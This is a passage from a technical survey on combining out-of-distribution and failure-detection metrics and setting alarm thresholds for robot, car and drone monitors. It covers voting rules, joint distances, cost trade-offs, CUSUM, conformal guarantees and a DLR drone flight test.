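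Requiring both scores also simplifies the false alarm guarantee. Each score can use the whole permitted rate, because the monitor can't raise more false alarms than either score does alone. But the guarantee doesn't cover separate quantiles for each time step, which gave FIPER its best results. Römer and colleagues also trained the first score on the same successful runs used for calibration, which they acknowledge breaks the strict guarantee. They recommend the "either" version where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive objects.

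Liu and colleagues later ran FIPER on OpenVLA. Going by their averages, FIPER missed 32% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 7%, while ReAP missed 19% and had a false alarm rate of 27%. FIPER's average alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP. The two monitors differ in much more than the voting rule, since ReAP, unlike FIPER, learns from failed runs. OpenVLA also normally produces a single action with no randomness, so Liu and colleagues had to generate artificial variation for FIPER's second score.

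Sentinel, the monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, uses the any-metric rule because its two detectors are meant to catch different kinds of failure. STAC, the plan-consistency detector, is meant to catch erratic behaviour. The robot replans before it has finished its planned actions, so STAC can add up how much the overlapping parts of successive plans differ. If the robot puts an object in the wrong place but its plans are consistent, STAC doesn't raise an alarm, and Sentinel relies on its other detector, a vision-language model, to detect the failure from video of the run.

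The detectors also work at different speeds. The vision-language model GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which would be too slow for a robot about to hit something but is acceptable for one that has stalled. Requiring both detectors to agree would delay every alarm until the slower one responded.

Adding a vision-language model to STAC helped more when the robot failed to make progress than when it failed erratically. In a simulated box-closing task with mostly erratic failures, STAC alone missed 1% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 6%. Adding the vision-language model was a poor trade there, because it removed only that 1% of misses and raised the false alarm rate to 13%. In tests where the robot mostly failed to make progress, STAC alone missed 56% of failures. The combination missed 7% and raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a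 chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and together they caught all 10. STAC gave the only false alarm in 10 successful runs.

If Sentinel had required both detectors to agree, it could have caught at most 44% of the failures in the second group of tests, because STAC caught no more than that. Requiring agreement works for FIPER because unfamiliar observations and undecided actions tend to occur together when the robot is failing.

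The covariance terms introduced earlier express the difference. For two metrics under the all-metric rule,

combined false alarm rate = a₁ × a₂ + c_in

combined miss rate = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) − c_out

A positive c_out raises the miss rate of the any-metric rule and lowers that of the all-metric rule. An engineer choosing between them therefore needs to know whether dangerous inputs disturb the metrics together or one at a time, and can't learn this from normal data.

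### One distance for all metrics

Voting reduces each metric to a yes or no, while a merged score keeps the values and can also detect combinations that are unusual even though no single value is. The simplest merged score that accounts for correlation is the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the metrics instead of the network's features. Its square, D², depends on the metrics' averages and covariance matrix on normal data. The metrics keep their original direction here, so both very high and very low values count as unusual. Engineers have used such a distance in a monitor on a test drone.

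Suppose brightness and the amount of edges are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 on normal images, because dark images show few edges. If both rules have a false alarm limit of 5%, the any-metric rule raises an alarm when either value is more than 2.24 standard deviations from its average, and the joint-distance rule raises one when D² exceeds 5.99.

| Brightness | Edges | D² | Any-metric rule | Joint distance |
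|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 above average | 1.5 above average | 2.4 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 1.5 above average | 1.5 below average | 45 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 2.3 above average | 2.3 above average | 5.6 | Alarm | No alarm |

The second row could be fog in daylight, which is bright but hides edges. The any-metric rule accepts this image because each value is ordinary by itself. In the third row both values are high, but they usually rise together, so the image is slightly less unusual by joint distance.

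Like other pooled scores, the joint distance is weaker when only one of many metrics shifts. With ten independent metrics and a 5% false alarm rate, it detects a shift of 3 standard deviations in one metric about half the time. The any-metric rule with upper and lower limits on each metric detects the same shift 60% of the time.

A Mahalanobis distance assumes that the metrics form a single bell-shaped cloud. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) used a mixture of several such clouds, fitted to existing OOD scores on normal images. Its monitor treats an input as unusual if its combination of scores has low probability density. The paper tested the monitor on five kinds of unfamiliar images, and the table shows the AUROC for a vision transformer, a common type of image network.

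| Score | New classes | Deliberate attacks | Synthetic images | Corrupted images | Several classes in one image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% |
| Mixture of scores | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

The mixture isn't the best on new classes, attacks or corrupted images, but it doesn't do badly on any type of test data. The all-layer distance scores 26.1% on images containing several classes, much worse than chance, because it gives most of them a more ordinary score than real training data. A density can flag such unusually low values, but a one-sided threshold can't. The improvement was smaller on a second network, ResNet-50, where the best single score averaged 71.9% and the best mixture 73.9%.

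### Votes and quantiles on image benchmarks

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) compares voting with more elaborate ways of merging scores. It uses four methods to combine small groups of scores drawn from a set of 28 OOD scores.

Their majority vote raises an alarm if at least half of the metrics cross their thresholds. With two metrics, one is enough, so the vote is the same as the any-metric rule. With four metrics, at least two must cross.

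The next two methods use the joint cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of normal inputs that score no higher than the new input on every metric. One method measures this share in the calibration set. The other calculates it from a fitted formula that uses a copula, a function that describes how the metrics depend on one another separately from how each one varies. Both methods raise an alarm if the share is high enough.

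This makes them behave somewhat like the all-metric rule. If an input scores higher than 99.9% of normal inputs on one metric but only 50% on another, the joint share can't exceed 50%. For two independent metrics and a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is a joint share of about 70%, so an input below the 70th percentile on either metric can't trigger an alarm, however extreme its other score is.

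The fourth method extends quantiles to several dimensions. Lists of scores from several metrics have no natural order from typical to extreme, as the values of a single metric do, so the method creates one. It places reference points on nested spheres and matches them to the calibration inputs' lists of scores so that the total squared distance between matched points is as small as possible. Inputs matched to the inner spheres are the most typical. The monitor draws a boundary around the scores matched to spheres up to a chosen one, and raises an alarm when an input's scores fall outside it.

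The table gives the AUROC for groups of up to four scores that one of their search methods selected. "Near" OOD images resemble the training classes and "far" ones don't. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 90.7% | 93.3% | 80.4% | 86.6% | 83.8% | 93.0% |
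| Majority vote | 91.1% | 95.6% | 81.9% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Joint distribution, counted | 90.2% | 96.1% | 82.2% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Joint distribution, copula | 90.7% | 96.7% | 81.8% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 95.1% |
| Multivariate quantiles | 90.9% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.5% |

The simple vote stays within about 1.2 percentage points of the best method in every column. The choice of scores can matter more than the choice of method. On near ImageNet-200 images, the copula reached 85.1% with the best pair of scores and 88.2% with the group in the table. Novello and colleagues found that combining more than four scores brought negligible improvement and sometimes made detection worse.

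Novello and colleagues chose the groups using half of the OOD images in each benchmark and tested them on the other half. An engineer without such images would have to use substitutes. When the researchers tried this with separate image collections, many of the selected groups still balanced near and far detection better than any single score. The methods also need separate normal data for fitting, calibration, selection and testing, which is a problem when data are scarce.

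### Multiplied and learned scores

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony) multiplies several existing scores, each oriented so that higher means more normal. It doubles the result when the class predicted by the network's ordinary output is also the class whose average features are closest to the image's. On one network, these two classifications agreed for 74% of normal ImageNet images but for only 32% to 52% of images from four OOD collections.

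At a 5% false alarm rate, the ensemble missed 27.6% of OOD images on that network, compared with 33.2% for the best existing method. On a vision transformer the gap was smaller, 26.1% against 27.1%. The ensemble's strength, like that of the mixture of scores, is that it performs consistently across image collections. On the first network, a single score called ViM missed fewer texture images than the ensemble (4.6% against 7.7%), but it missed 55% to 68% of images in the other three collections.

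Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that multiplying scores separates normal and OOD inputs at least as well as the best single score. The proof measures separation by the difference between the two groups' average scores. This is a weak measure, because doubling every score doubles the difference without changing any decision. The proof also assumes that the scores vary together more strongly on normal inputs than on OOD ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is. Multiplying scores also lets a reassuring score cancel an alarming one, since doubling one factor offsets halving another.

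Another option is to learn the rule from examples. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues did this for software that identifies species in photographs. They calculated 19 OOD measures for each image and trained a random forest on them to distinguish normal images from OOD ones. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which checks a series of conditions, such as whether one measure is above 0.4 and, if so, whether another is below 2. It can learn that a measure matters only when another has a certain value, which neither a vote nor a weighted sum can express.

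The forest detected far more OOD images than the species model's top probability did, at a false alarm rate of about 1% on images that the model had classified correctly.

| Species model | OOD images | Top probability detects | Random forest detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | Objects and scenes without organisms | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| Eight broad groups of organisms | Objects and scenes without organisms | 19.3% | 85.8% |
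| Norwegian vertebrates | Plants, insects and other non-vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |

The forest also rejected 22.5% of the images that the second model had confidently assigned to a badly wrong group. The top probability rejected none of these images, because it was high for all of them.

These results measure learned fusion only on known kinds of OOD input. Hogeweg and colleagues trained the forest on four fifths of the images from each OOD collection and tested it on the rest, so the test images were similar to the training examples. Its miss rate could be much higher for an unfamiliar kind of input. If all the OOD training examples were daylight photographs, brightness would not help distinguish them from normal images, and the forest would learn to ignore it. It might then accept a completely dark image that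 a simple brightness limit would reject.

### Finding the cause of a merged alarm

If an any-metric monitor's log shows that brightness was too low, an engineer can check the camera or collect night images. A merged score of 0.93 doesn't show which metric was out of range.

Recording the individual metrics alongside the merged score helps, but doesn't always identify the cause. In the fog example, brightness and edges were both within their usual ranges, and only the combination was unusual. An engineer can see this by plotting the point when there are two metrics, but it is much harder with 19.

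Hogeweg and colleagues analyzed their random forest with SHAP, which divides a model's output into a contribution from each input. Measures based on the most similar training images mattered most for the model with eight broad groups, while probability-based measures mattered most for the other two models. Some measures that performed poorly alone made important contributions in combination. But a SHAP value describes how the forest used a measure, which may differ from what was physically wrong with the image.

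An engineer can also keep limits on a few individual metrics alongside the merged score and raise an alarm if any of these metrics, or the merged score, crosses its limit. This is the any-metric rule with the merged score as one more metric, so the individual limits need a share of the permitted false alarm rate. If the total is 5%, the merged score could have 4% and the individual limits 1% between them. The monitor would still reject the completely dark image, and the log would record which limit was crossed.

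## Choosing thresholds when dangerous inputs are rare and checks are repeated

To set thresholds, an engineer needs to know how common OOD inputs are, how much harm each kind of error does and how often the monitor checks. A 5% false alarm rate may be acceptable for a monitor that screens a few photographs a day, but not for one that checks a car's camera 15 times a second on roads where dangerous inputs are rare.

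### Weighing misses against false alarms

Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD, c_M the average cost of a missed detection and c_F the average cost of a false alarm. The average cost per input is

expected cost = p × c_M × (miss rate) + (1 − p) × c_F × (false alarm rate)

The best thresholds minimize this. The costs affect the choice only through their ratio, c_M/c_F, so the engineer can decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss without putting a price on an accident.

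The table applies the rule to the normally distributed metric from earlier sections, which shifts by 3 standard deviations on OOD inputs. One input in 1,000 is OOD.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 500 | 1.73 | 4.2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |

The customary 5% target is the best choice here only if a miss costs about 650 times as much as a false alarm.

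The same rule tells an engineer when an extra metric is worth adding. If the existing thresholds stay where they are, the metric lowers the expected cost when

c_M / c_F > ((1 − p) / p) × (added false alarm rate / added detection rate)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and adding a metric catches another 2% of the OOD inputs but raises false alarms on another 1% of the normal ones. In a million inputs, the metric catches 20 more of the 1,000 OOD inputs and adds 9,990 false alarms, or about 500 for each extra detection. It is worth adding only if missing an OOD input is worse than about 500 false alarms.

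For ReAP, the robot monitor with two branches, whether to add the image detector to the predictor depends heavily on the robot's control model. If one run in ten fails, adding it is worthwhile with OpenVLA when a missed failure is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. With π₀ the break-even ratio is 0.7, so the detector is worth adding even if a false alarm is slightly worse than a miss.

If the existing monitor has a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, adding a metric that alarms at random is worthwhile only when a miss is at least 19,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the engineer might as well stop the system on every input. Some popular metrics are close to random. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested whether simulated robots that broke a speed limit more often were also more likely to fail their task. The AUROC was 0.69, 0.52 and 0.41 for three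 control models, where 0.5 is chance. How often the robot reversed direction predicted failure much better, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.79 for the same models. Speed limits may still prevent damage, but as a failure detector they mostly add false alarms.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of OOD inputs and has a 5% false alarm rate. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, then 100,000 inputs include 100 OOD ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only 95 of 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

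In general, by Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

where d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

Better detection barely helps in the last row. Even if the monitor caught every OOD input, only 2% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

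A benchmark with equal numbers of normal and OOD inputs corresponds to the first row, so it makes alarms look more reliable than an operator will find them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to give users of a robot monitor a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. The minimum was between 58% and 71% in the paper's tests, but it depends on how often the robot fails. If a monitor catches at least 60% of failures and has a false alarm rate of at most 15%, the guaranteed minimum is 80% when half the runs fail and about 4% when one run in 100 does.

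### How false alarms become dangerous

The expected-cost formula assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. An operator who has checked 50 alarms and found nothing wrong has good reason to respond more slowly to the next one, or to ignore it. The share of OOD inputs that the operator deals with is then the detection rate multiplied by the share of alarms acted on. Suppose a new metric raises detection from 90% to 92%, but its false alarms reduce the share of alarms acted on from 90% to 85%. The operator now deals with 78% of OOD inputs instead of 81%, so the metric has made the system less safe.

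False alarms can also cause accidents, for example when a car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it. Suppose one needless emergency stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, and one missed detection in three leads to an equally serious one. A miss is then about 333 times as likely to cause a crash as a false alarm is, and the metric with a break-even ratio of 500 would cause more crashes than it prevented.

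The people who run a system may respond to false alarms by weakening its safety functions. Uber did this before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Fortune (2018), the car's system identified Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street, as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was needed. But Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

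Uber's software had a further safeguard against false alarms. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking by one second while the car handed control to the safety driver. She began to brake only after the car had hit Herzberg. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared loses 25 km/h in one second, and the delay used up most of the time in which braking could have softened the impact. We can't tell from one crash how often such measures do harm.

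### Fifteen checks a second

A monitor that checks 15 frames a second makes 54,000 checks an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, it flags about 540 normal frames an hour. If every flagged frame stops the car, then a single metric crossing its threshold on a single frame is enough to stop it. With four metrics, the monitor makes 216,000 comparisons an hour, and any one of them can stop the car.

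Stricter thresholds alone can't easily solve this. To flag only one normal frame in ten hours, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of one in 540,000 per frame. Setting that threshold by the quantile rule would require at least 539,999 independent calibration frames, and the monitor would then miss many more OOD inputs.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If frames are independent, the probability that three normal frames in a row all cross a 1% threshold is one in a million, or about one false alarm every 19 hours. The minimum delay is only 0.13 seconds, the time between the first and third frames. The delay can be much longer if the metric flags only some of the OOD frames, because every unflagged frame resets the count.

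The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is more forgiving. The monitor keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

where x_t is 1 if frame t is flagged and 0 if it isn't, and k is an allowance for occasional flags. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. With k = 0.25 and h = 2.25, each flagged frame adds 0.75 and each unflagged frame subtracts 0.25, but the total never falls below zero. Three flagged frames in a row trigger the alarm, as before. So do two flagged frames, an unflagged one and two more flagged ones, which bring the total to 2.75. The persistence rule would still be waiting at that point.

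The table compares the rules for independent frames. The waits are averages from the first OOD frame, and 15 frames are one second.

| Rule | False alarms | Wait if 90% of OOD frames cross the threshold | Wait if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged frame | 540 an hour | 1.1 frames | 2 frames |
| Three in a row | One in 19 hours | 3.7 frames | 14 frames |
| CUSUM | One in 16 hours | 3.5 frames | 8.5 frames |

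CUSUM has almost the same false alarm rate as the persistence rule and is considerably faster when the metric is unreliable. Gupta's CUSUM uses a smaller allowance, subtracting only the expected share of flagged normal frames, such as 0.01, so normal input doesn't pull the total down on average. With that allowance and the limit of 2.25, the monitor in the table would raise a false alarm in less than a minute. The engineer would need a much higher limit, which would lengthen the delay.

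### Why consecutive frames break the arithmetic

Two frames taken a fifteenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If a normal frame is unusual enough to cross the threshold, perhaps because the car has entered a deep shadow, the next one probably is too. Flagged frames still average 540 an hour, but they come in clusters.

Suppose that when a normal frame is flagged, the next one is also flagged with a probability of 90%. The 540 flagged frames then form about 54 clusters, averaging ten frames each, and 81% of the clusters contain at least three frames. The three-in-a-row rule therefore gives 44 false alarms an hour instead of one every 19 hours. CUSUM does no better, since it also alarms whenever three frames in a row are flagged. The persistence rule would have to wait for 39 flagged frames in a row, which takes 2.5 seconds, to reduce false alarms to one an hour.

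For a fast car, 2.5 seconds may be too long. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tested a monitor on simulated emergency braking in increasingly heavy rain. In one run without a monitor, the car was 98 metres from a stopped vehicle and travelling at 97 km/h, a speed at which it covers 67 metres in 2.5 seconds.

That monitor uses the size of each p-value as well as whether it crosses a threshold. It builds a martingale, a running product like the winnings from a series of fair bets against the input being normal. In one simple version, each p-value multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three in a row multiply it by 125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. For independent normal inputs the factor averages 1, so the total tends not to grow. The published version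 averages over many such bets, which avoids choosing the exponent in advance.

Correlation between frames also makes the martingale unreliable. Ten almost identical frames with a p-value of 0.1 multiply it by 98, although together they are hardly better evidence than one frame. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection* acknowledges that the martingale keeps rising on time-correlated frames even when the input is normal, and offers two remedies. One detector considers only a short window of recent frames, so old evidence drops out. The other uses a generative network to produce several variations of the current frame, calculates a p-value for each and feeds the resulting martingale into a CUSUM. The variations give the test more p-values without waiting for more frames, but they all derive from one camera image, so they can't show whether the next image will look normal again.

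### One threshold for a whole run

When a robot repeats a task, the engineer can deal with correlation more cleanly by limiting the probability of any false alarm during a successful run, instead of the false alarm rate per frame. Each calibration run then gives one number, so only the runs need to be exchangeable, not the steps within them.

A single constant threshold for the whole run can be wasteful, because scores normally rise and fall as the task proceeds. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that changes over time:

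1. Record the score at every time step of many successful runs, and split the runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the average score μ_t at each time step and a width s_t, which can be larger at steps where successful runs vary more.
3. For each run in the second group, find its largest value of (score − μ_t)/s_t over the whole run.
4. Choose a multiplier h that only a share α of these largest values exceed. Raise an alarm as soon as a new run's score exceeds μ_t + h × s_t.

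A new successful run then has about an α probability of crossing the threshold at some point. Guaranteeing that this probability is at most α requires the small rank correction described earlier. Xu and colleagues had 23 successful real-robot runs of towel folding for the last two steps. With that many runs and a 5% target, the corrected threshold gives an average false alarm rate of 4.2%, while the plain 95% quantile gives 8.3%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile, so it describes its error level as approximate.

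This kind of time-varying threshold has no built-in waiting period and can raise alarms much earlier. STAC, the plan-consistency detector, compares its running total with one constant limit. The total can only grow, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* can guarantee the false alarm rate at every step by checking only the totals at the end of successful calibration runs. But a limit that fits a finished run is far too high for a run that has just begun. When Xu and colleagues replaced the constant limit with a time-varying threshold in a task where the robot puts a square nut on a peg, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, so the old alarm typically came too late to be useful. Detection was faster in all eight simulated settings, although a weighted accuracy measure got worse in three.

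*Foresight* (2026) uses the same construction to control false alarms over a whole run. Such per-run rates are not directly comparable with per-frame rates. A robot that completes one successful run a minute, with a 5% false alarm rate per run, stops needlessly three times an hour on average. A car on a long drive has no natural run, so its engineer would have to define one, such as a trip of up to an hour. The STAC guarantee covers only runs no longer than the calibration runs.

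The runs may also stop being exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that its guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use, because hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change how they behave. When Xu and colleagues tested real robots with a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour, some thresholds set under the original conditions flagged every run, including the successful ones.

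### Limiting misses with examples of danger

Limiting the miss rate requires examples of dangerous situations, not just normal data, and future dangers must resemble those examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the conformal method in reverse. Its driver-warning system predicts where nearby cars will be and turns the prediction into a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car.

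Suppose an engineer has recorded n situations that turned out to be dangerous, and the system warns unless a new situation scores as safer than all of them. If the new situation is dangerous and exchangeable with the recorded ones, the system misses it with probability 1/(n + 1), by the same reasoning as for the range rule. So 19 examples are enough for a miss rate of 5%.

The full algorithm lets the engineer tolerate a share ε of misses, so that the system doesn't have to warn about everything that resembles the mildest example. Its miss rate is at most

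ε + 1/(n + 1)

For an overall limit of 5%, this slightly cautious formula requires at least 20 examples. With fewer, the system has to warn every time. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30. They once describe the result as a 5% "false positive rate", but the guarantee is about misses. They also prove that no rule using only the ranking of scores can do much better with too few examples. With ten examples and a 5% limit on misses, such a rule must have a false alarm rate of at least 45%.

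This guarantee is an average over the sets of examples the engineer might have collected. For a guarantee that holds for one particular set, with a 5% miss rate and 90% confidence, 45 examples are enough if the system warns about everything that looks at least as dangerous as the mildest of them. This follows from the Beta distribution used earlier for false alarms. Luo and colleagues argue that the number of examples must be proportional to 1/ε², which gives about 460 here, but that is too pessimistic. The guarantee is just as strong with 45 examples, though the system raises more false alarms.

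In the driving tests, Luo and colleagues had 50 to 70 dangerous examples from nuScenes, a collection of real traffic recordings. Miss rates stayed within the limit, and false alarm rates were well below 1%. Predicting whether a robot would drop an object was harder. The false alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. If one grasp in ten fails, the expected-cost rule favors the setting with the 5% miss rate when a missed failure is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

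The guarantee doesn't depend on how common dangerous situations are, because engineers set the threshold using only dangerous examples. They can stage or seek out such situations without invalidating the guarantee, as long as the staged ones are representative. The share of alarms that are real still depends on how rare dangerous situations are.

Luo and colleagues point out that an average guarantee means more to one driver, who may face a single collision in a lifetime, than to a company with a large fleet, whose misses might all happen together. They found little sign of this in their data and call the variation between repeated trials very low. However, they report a variance of 0.0014 for ε = 0.06, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A fleet's monitor with a nominal miss rate of 6% could easily have an actual miss rate of 10%.

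### Warnings that come in time

Many tests count an alarm as a detection even if it sounds as the robot hits the table, too late to prevent the collision. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, therefore count late alarms as misses. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, on aircraft whose exact handling was unknown. A flight became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity. They set the threshold using readings from 0.25 seconds before that moment in 50 unsafe flights. In simulated tests the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, but 0.25 seconds is roughly a person's simple reaction time, so a pilot would have almost no time left to correct the aircraft.

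Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, let the user choose the lead time. They prove that the rate of failures without a warning at least that early stays below a limit the user also chooses. A monitor could meet this limit by warning constantly, so they also train it to keep false alarms low. In small problems where they could calculate the best possible false alarm rate, the monitor came close to it. They also tested it on simulated walking humanoids and on quadcopters avoiding obstacles.

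Podolinsky and colleagues search for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, both keeps false alarms below a set limit and catches a required share of failures before or when they begin. If the calibration runs don't support any such threshold, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. Getting no threshold can be more useful than getting one that doesn't work, because the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor needs better metrics, more data or looser limits.

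### Thresholds that learn from people

Someone has to identify the dangerous examples. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people watch recordings of a robot and flag the moments when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The method marks out a region of similar states that will contain a chosen share of future errors, and warns when the robot enters it. Nobody has to define "unsafe", which helps when safety is partly a matter of judgement.

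Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, keep collecting examples after deployment. In their system, an expert examines every input that the monitor flags, such as a brain scan that may show an unfamiliar disease, and says whether it is OOD. They use "false positive" to mean a missed detection. They note that on a common benchmark, setting thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate led to miss rates of 60% to 96%.

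The system sends the expert a small random share of the inputs it accepts, as well as inputs it flags, so that it can estimate how many OOD inputs it misses. If the share is 1%, each OOD input found this way counts as 100, because about 99 similar ones probably went unexamined. After each answer, the system estimates the miss rate for every possible threshold and adds a safety margin for sampling error. Among the thresholds whose estimate plus margin stays within the limit, it picks the one with the fewest false alarms.

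The system starts by sending everything to the expert and loosens the threshold only as evidence accumulates. This may take a very long time if OOD inputs are rare. For a 5% miss limit, 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 10% chance of error, the published margin doesn't shrink to 5% until the expert has confirmed about 17,000 OOD inputs. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, that means examining about 17 million inputs. The method is more realistic for a hospital that regularly receives unfamiliar scans than for a car that rarely encounters an unfamiliar object and can't wait for an expert's answer.

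### Dangers unlike the examples

Every limit on misses in this section assumes that future dangers come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold to miss 5% of dangers that shift a normally distributed metric by 3 standard deviations, which gives a false alarm rate of 8.8%. If a new kind of danger shifts the metric by only 1.5 standard deviations, the monitor misses 44% of those cases, and the engineer could not have predicted this from the calibration data. Even if a new kind makes up only a tenth of all dangerous inputs, missing every one raises the overall miss rate from 5% to 14.5%.

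Human feedback can correct the threshold, but only after the new danger has appeared often enough to affect the estimate. Vishwakarma and colleagues guarantee their limit on missed detections only while the distributions stay the same. When conditions change, they discard older feedback, which shortens the period in which the monitor exceeds the limit but doesn't eliminate it.

Experimental evidence on how quickly the guarantees fail is mixed. Katz and colleagues report that the rate of unwarned failures rose "relatively gracefully" when test conditions differed from calibration. Podolinsky and colleagues tested their monitor on tasks it had never seen, including some that required entirely new skills. Of the experiments in which their method found a threshold, 57% to 90% met the required early detection rate, depending on the limits, and 40% to 86% met the false alarm limit. A standard conformal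 threshold met its false alarm limit in at most 21% of experiments, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the standard method also had to produce a threshold in the difficult cases.

An engineer can use the any-metric rule to combine a warning system for known dangers with general OOD metrics. The guarantee for known dangers still holds, because extra alarms can't increase misses. The general metrics may catch a danger that resembles none of the examples, and the union bound limits how much they can add to the false alarm rate. Adding metrics with a combined false alarm rate of 1% to the system in the example above would raise its total from 8.8% to at most 9.8%.

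## Monitors for landing aircraft: a flight test and a runway experiment

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a multi-metric monitor on a drone. Dario and colleagues later ran a similar image check on runway pictures and counted the model errors it caught and the correct outputs it rejected.

### A drone that looks for people

The drone stood in for an air taxi approaching a vertiport, a landing pad for small passenger aircraft. A small neural network, YOLOv7-tiny, processed up to 15 images a second from a downward-facing camera and drew a box around each person it found. If the network misses someone, the aircraft may land on them. A false detection makes the aircraft wait, divert or ask a pilot for help, which is safe as long as one of those options remains.

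Torens and colleagues set one group of limits for the aircraft and a tighter one for the network.

| Quantity | Aircraft limits | Network limits |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The network's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. People look smaller from higher up, so the altitude range is based on the heights at which the team planned to collect images. The team usually flew its drones at up to 10 m/s, and early tests at those speeds gave sharp pictures. The camera is fixed to the drone and tilts when the drone accelerates or brakes, by an estimated 10° at most. The geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, ensures that the background is plain airfield rather than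 trees, cars and houses.

One monitor checks these four conditions, and another checks four properties of each image, which the team chose after interviewing experts on machine perception. Brightness is the average grey value and saturation the average strength of colour, both scaled from 0 to 1. The edge value is the share of pixels that respond strongly to a filter for abrupt changes in brightness. Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread:

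H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, and the sum runs over all 256 values. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, 8, gives 0 for an image with a single grey value and 1 for an image that uses every grey value equally. The team used entropy as a stand-in for contrast, which has no standard formula.

Torens and colleagues mention the any-metric rule as one way to combine the four image properties, but they used the joint Mahalanobis distance described earlier. If the properties were independent and normally distributed, and both rules had a 5% false alarm rate, the any-metric rule would raise an alarm when one property was 2.5 standard deviations from its average. With the other three properties exactly average, the joint distance would raise an alarm only at 3.1 standard deviations. They describe their cutoff as a trade-off between the network's accuracy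 and its availability, but give no target false alarm rate.

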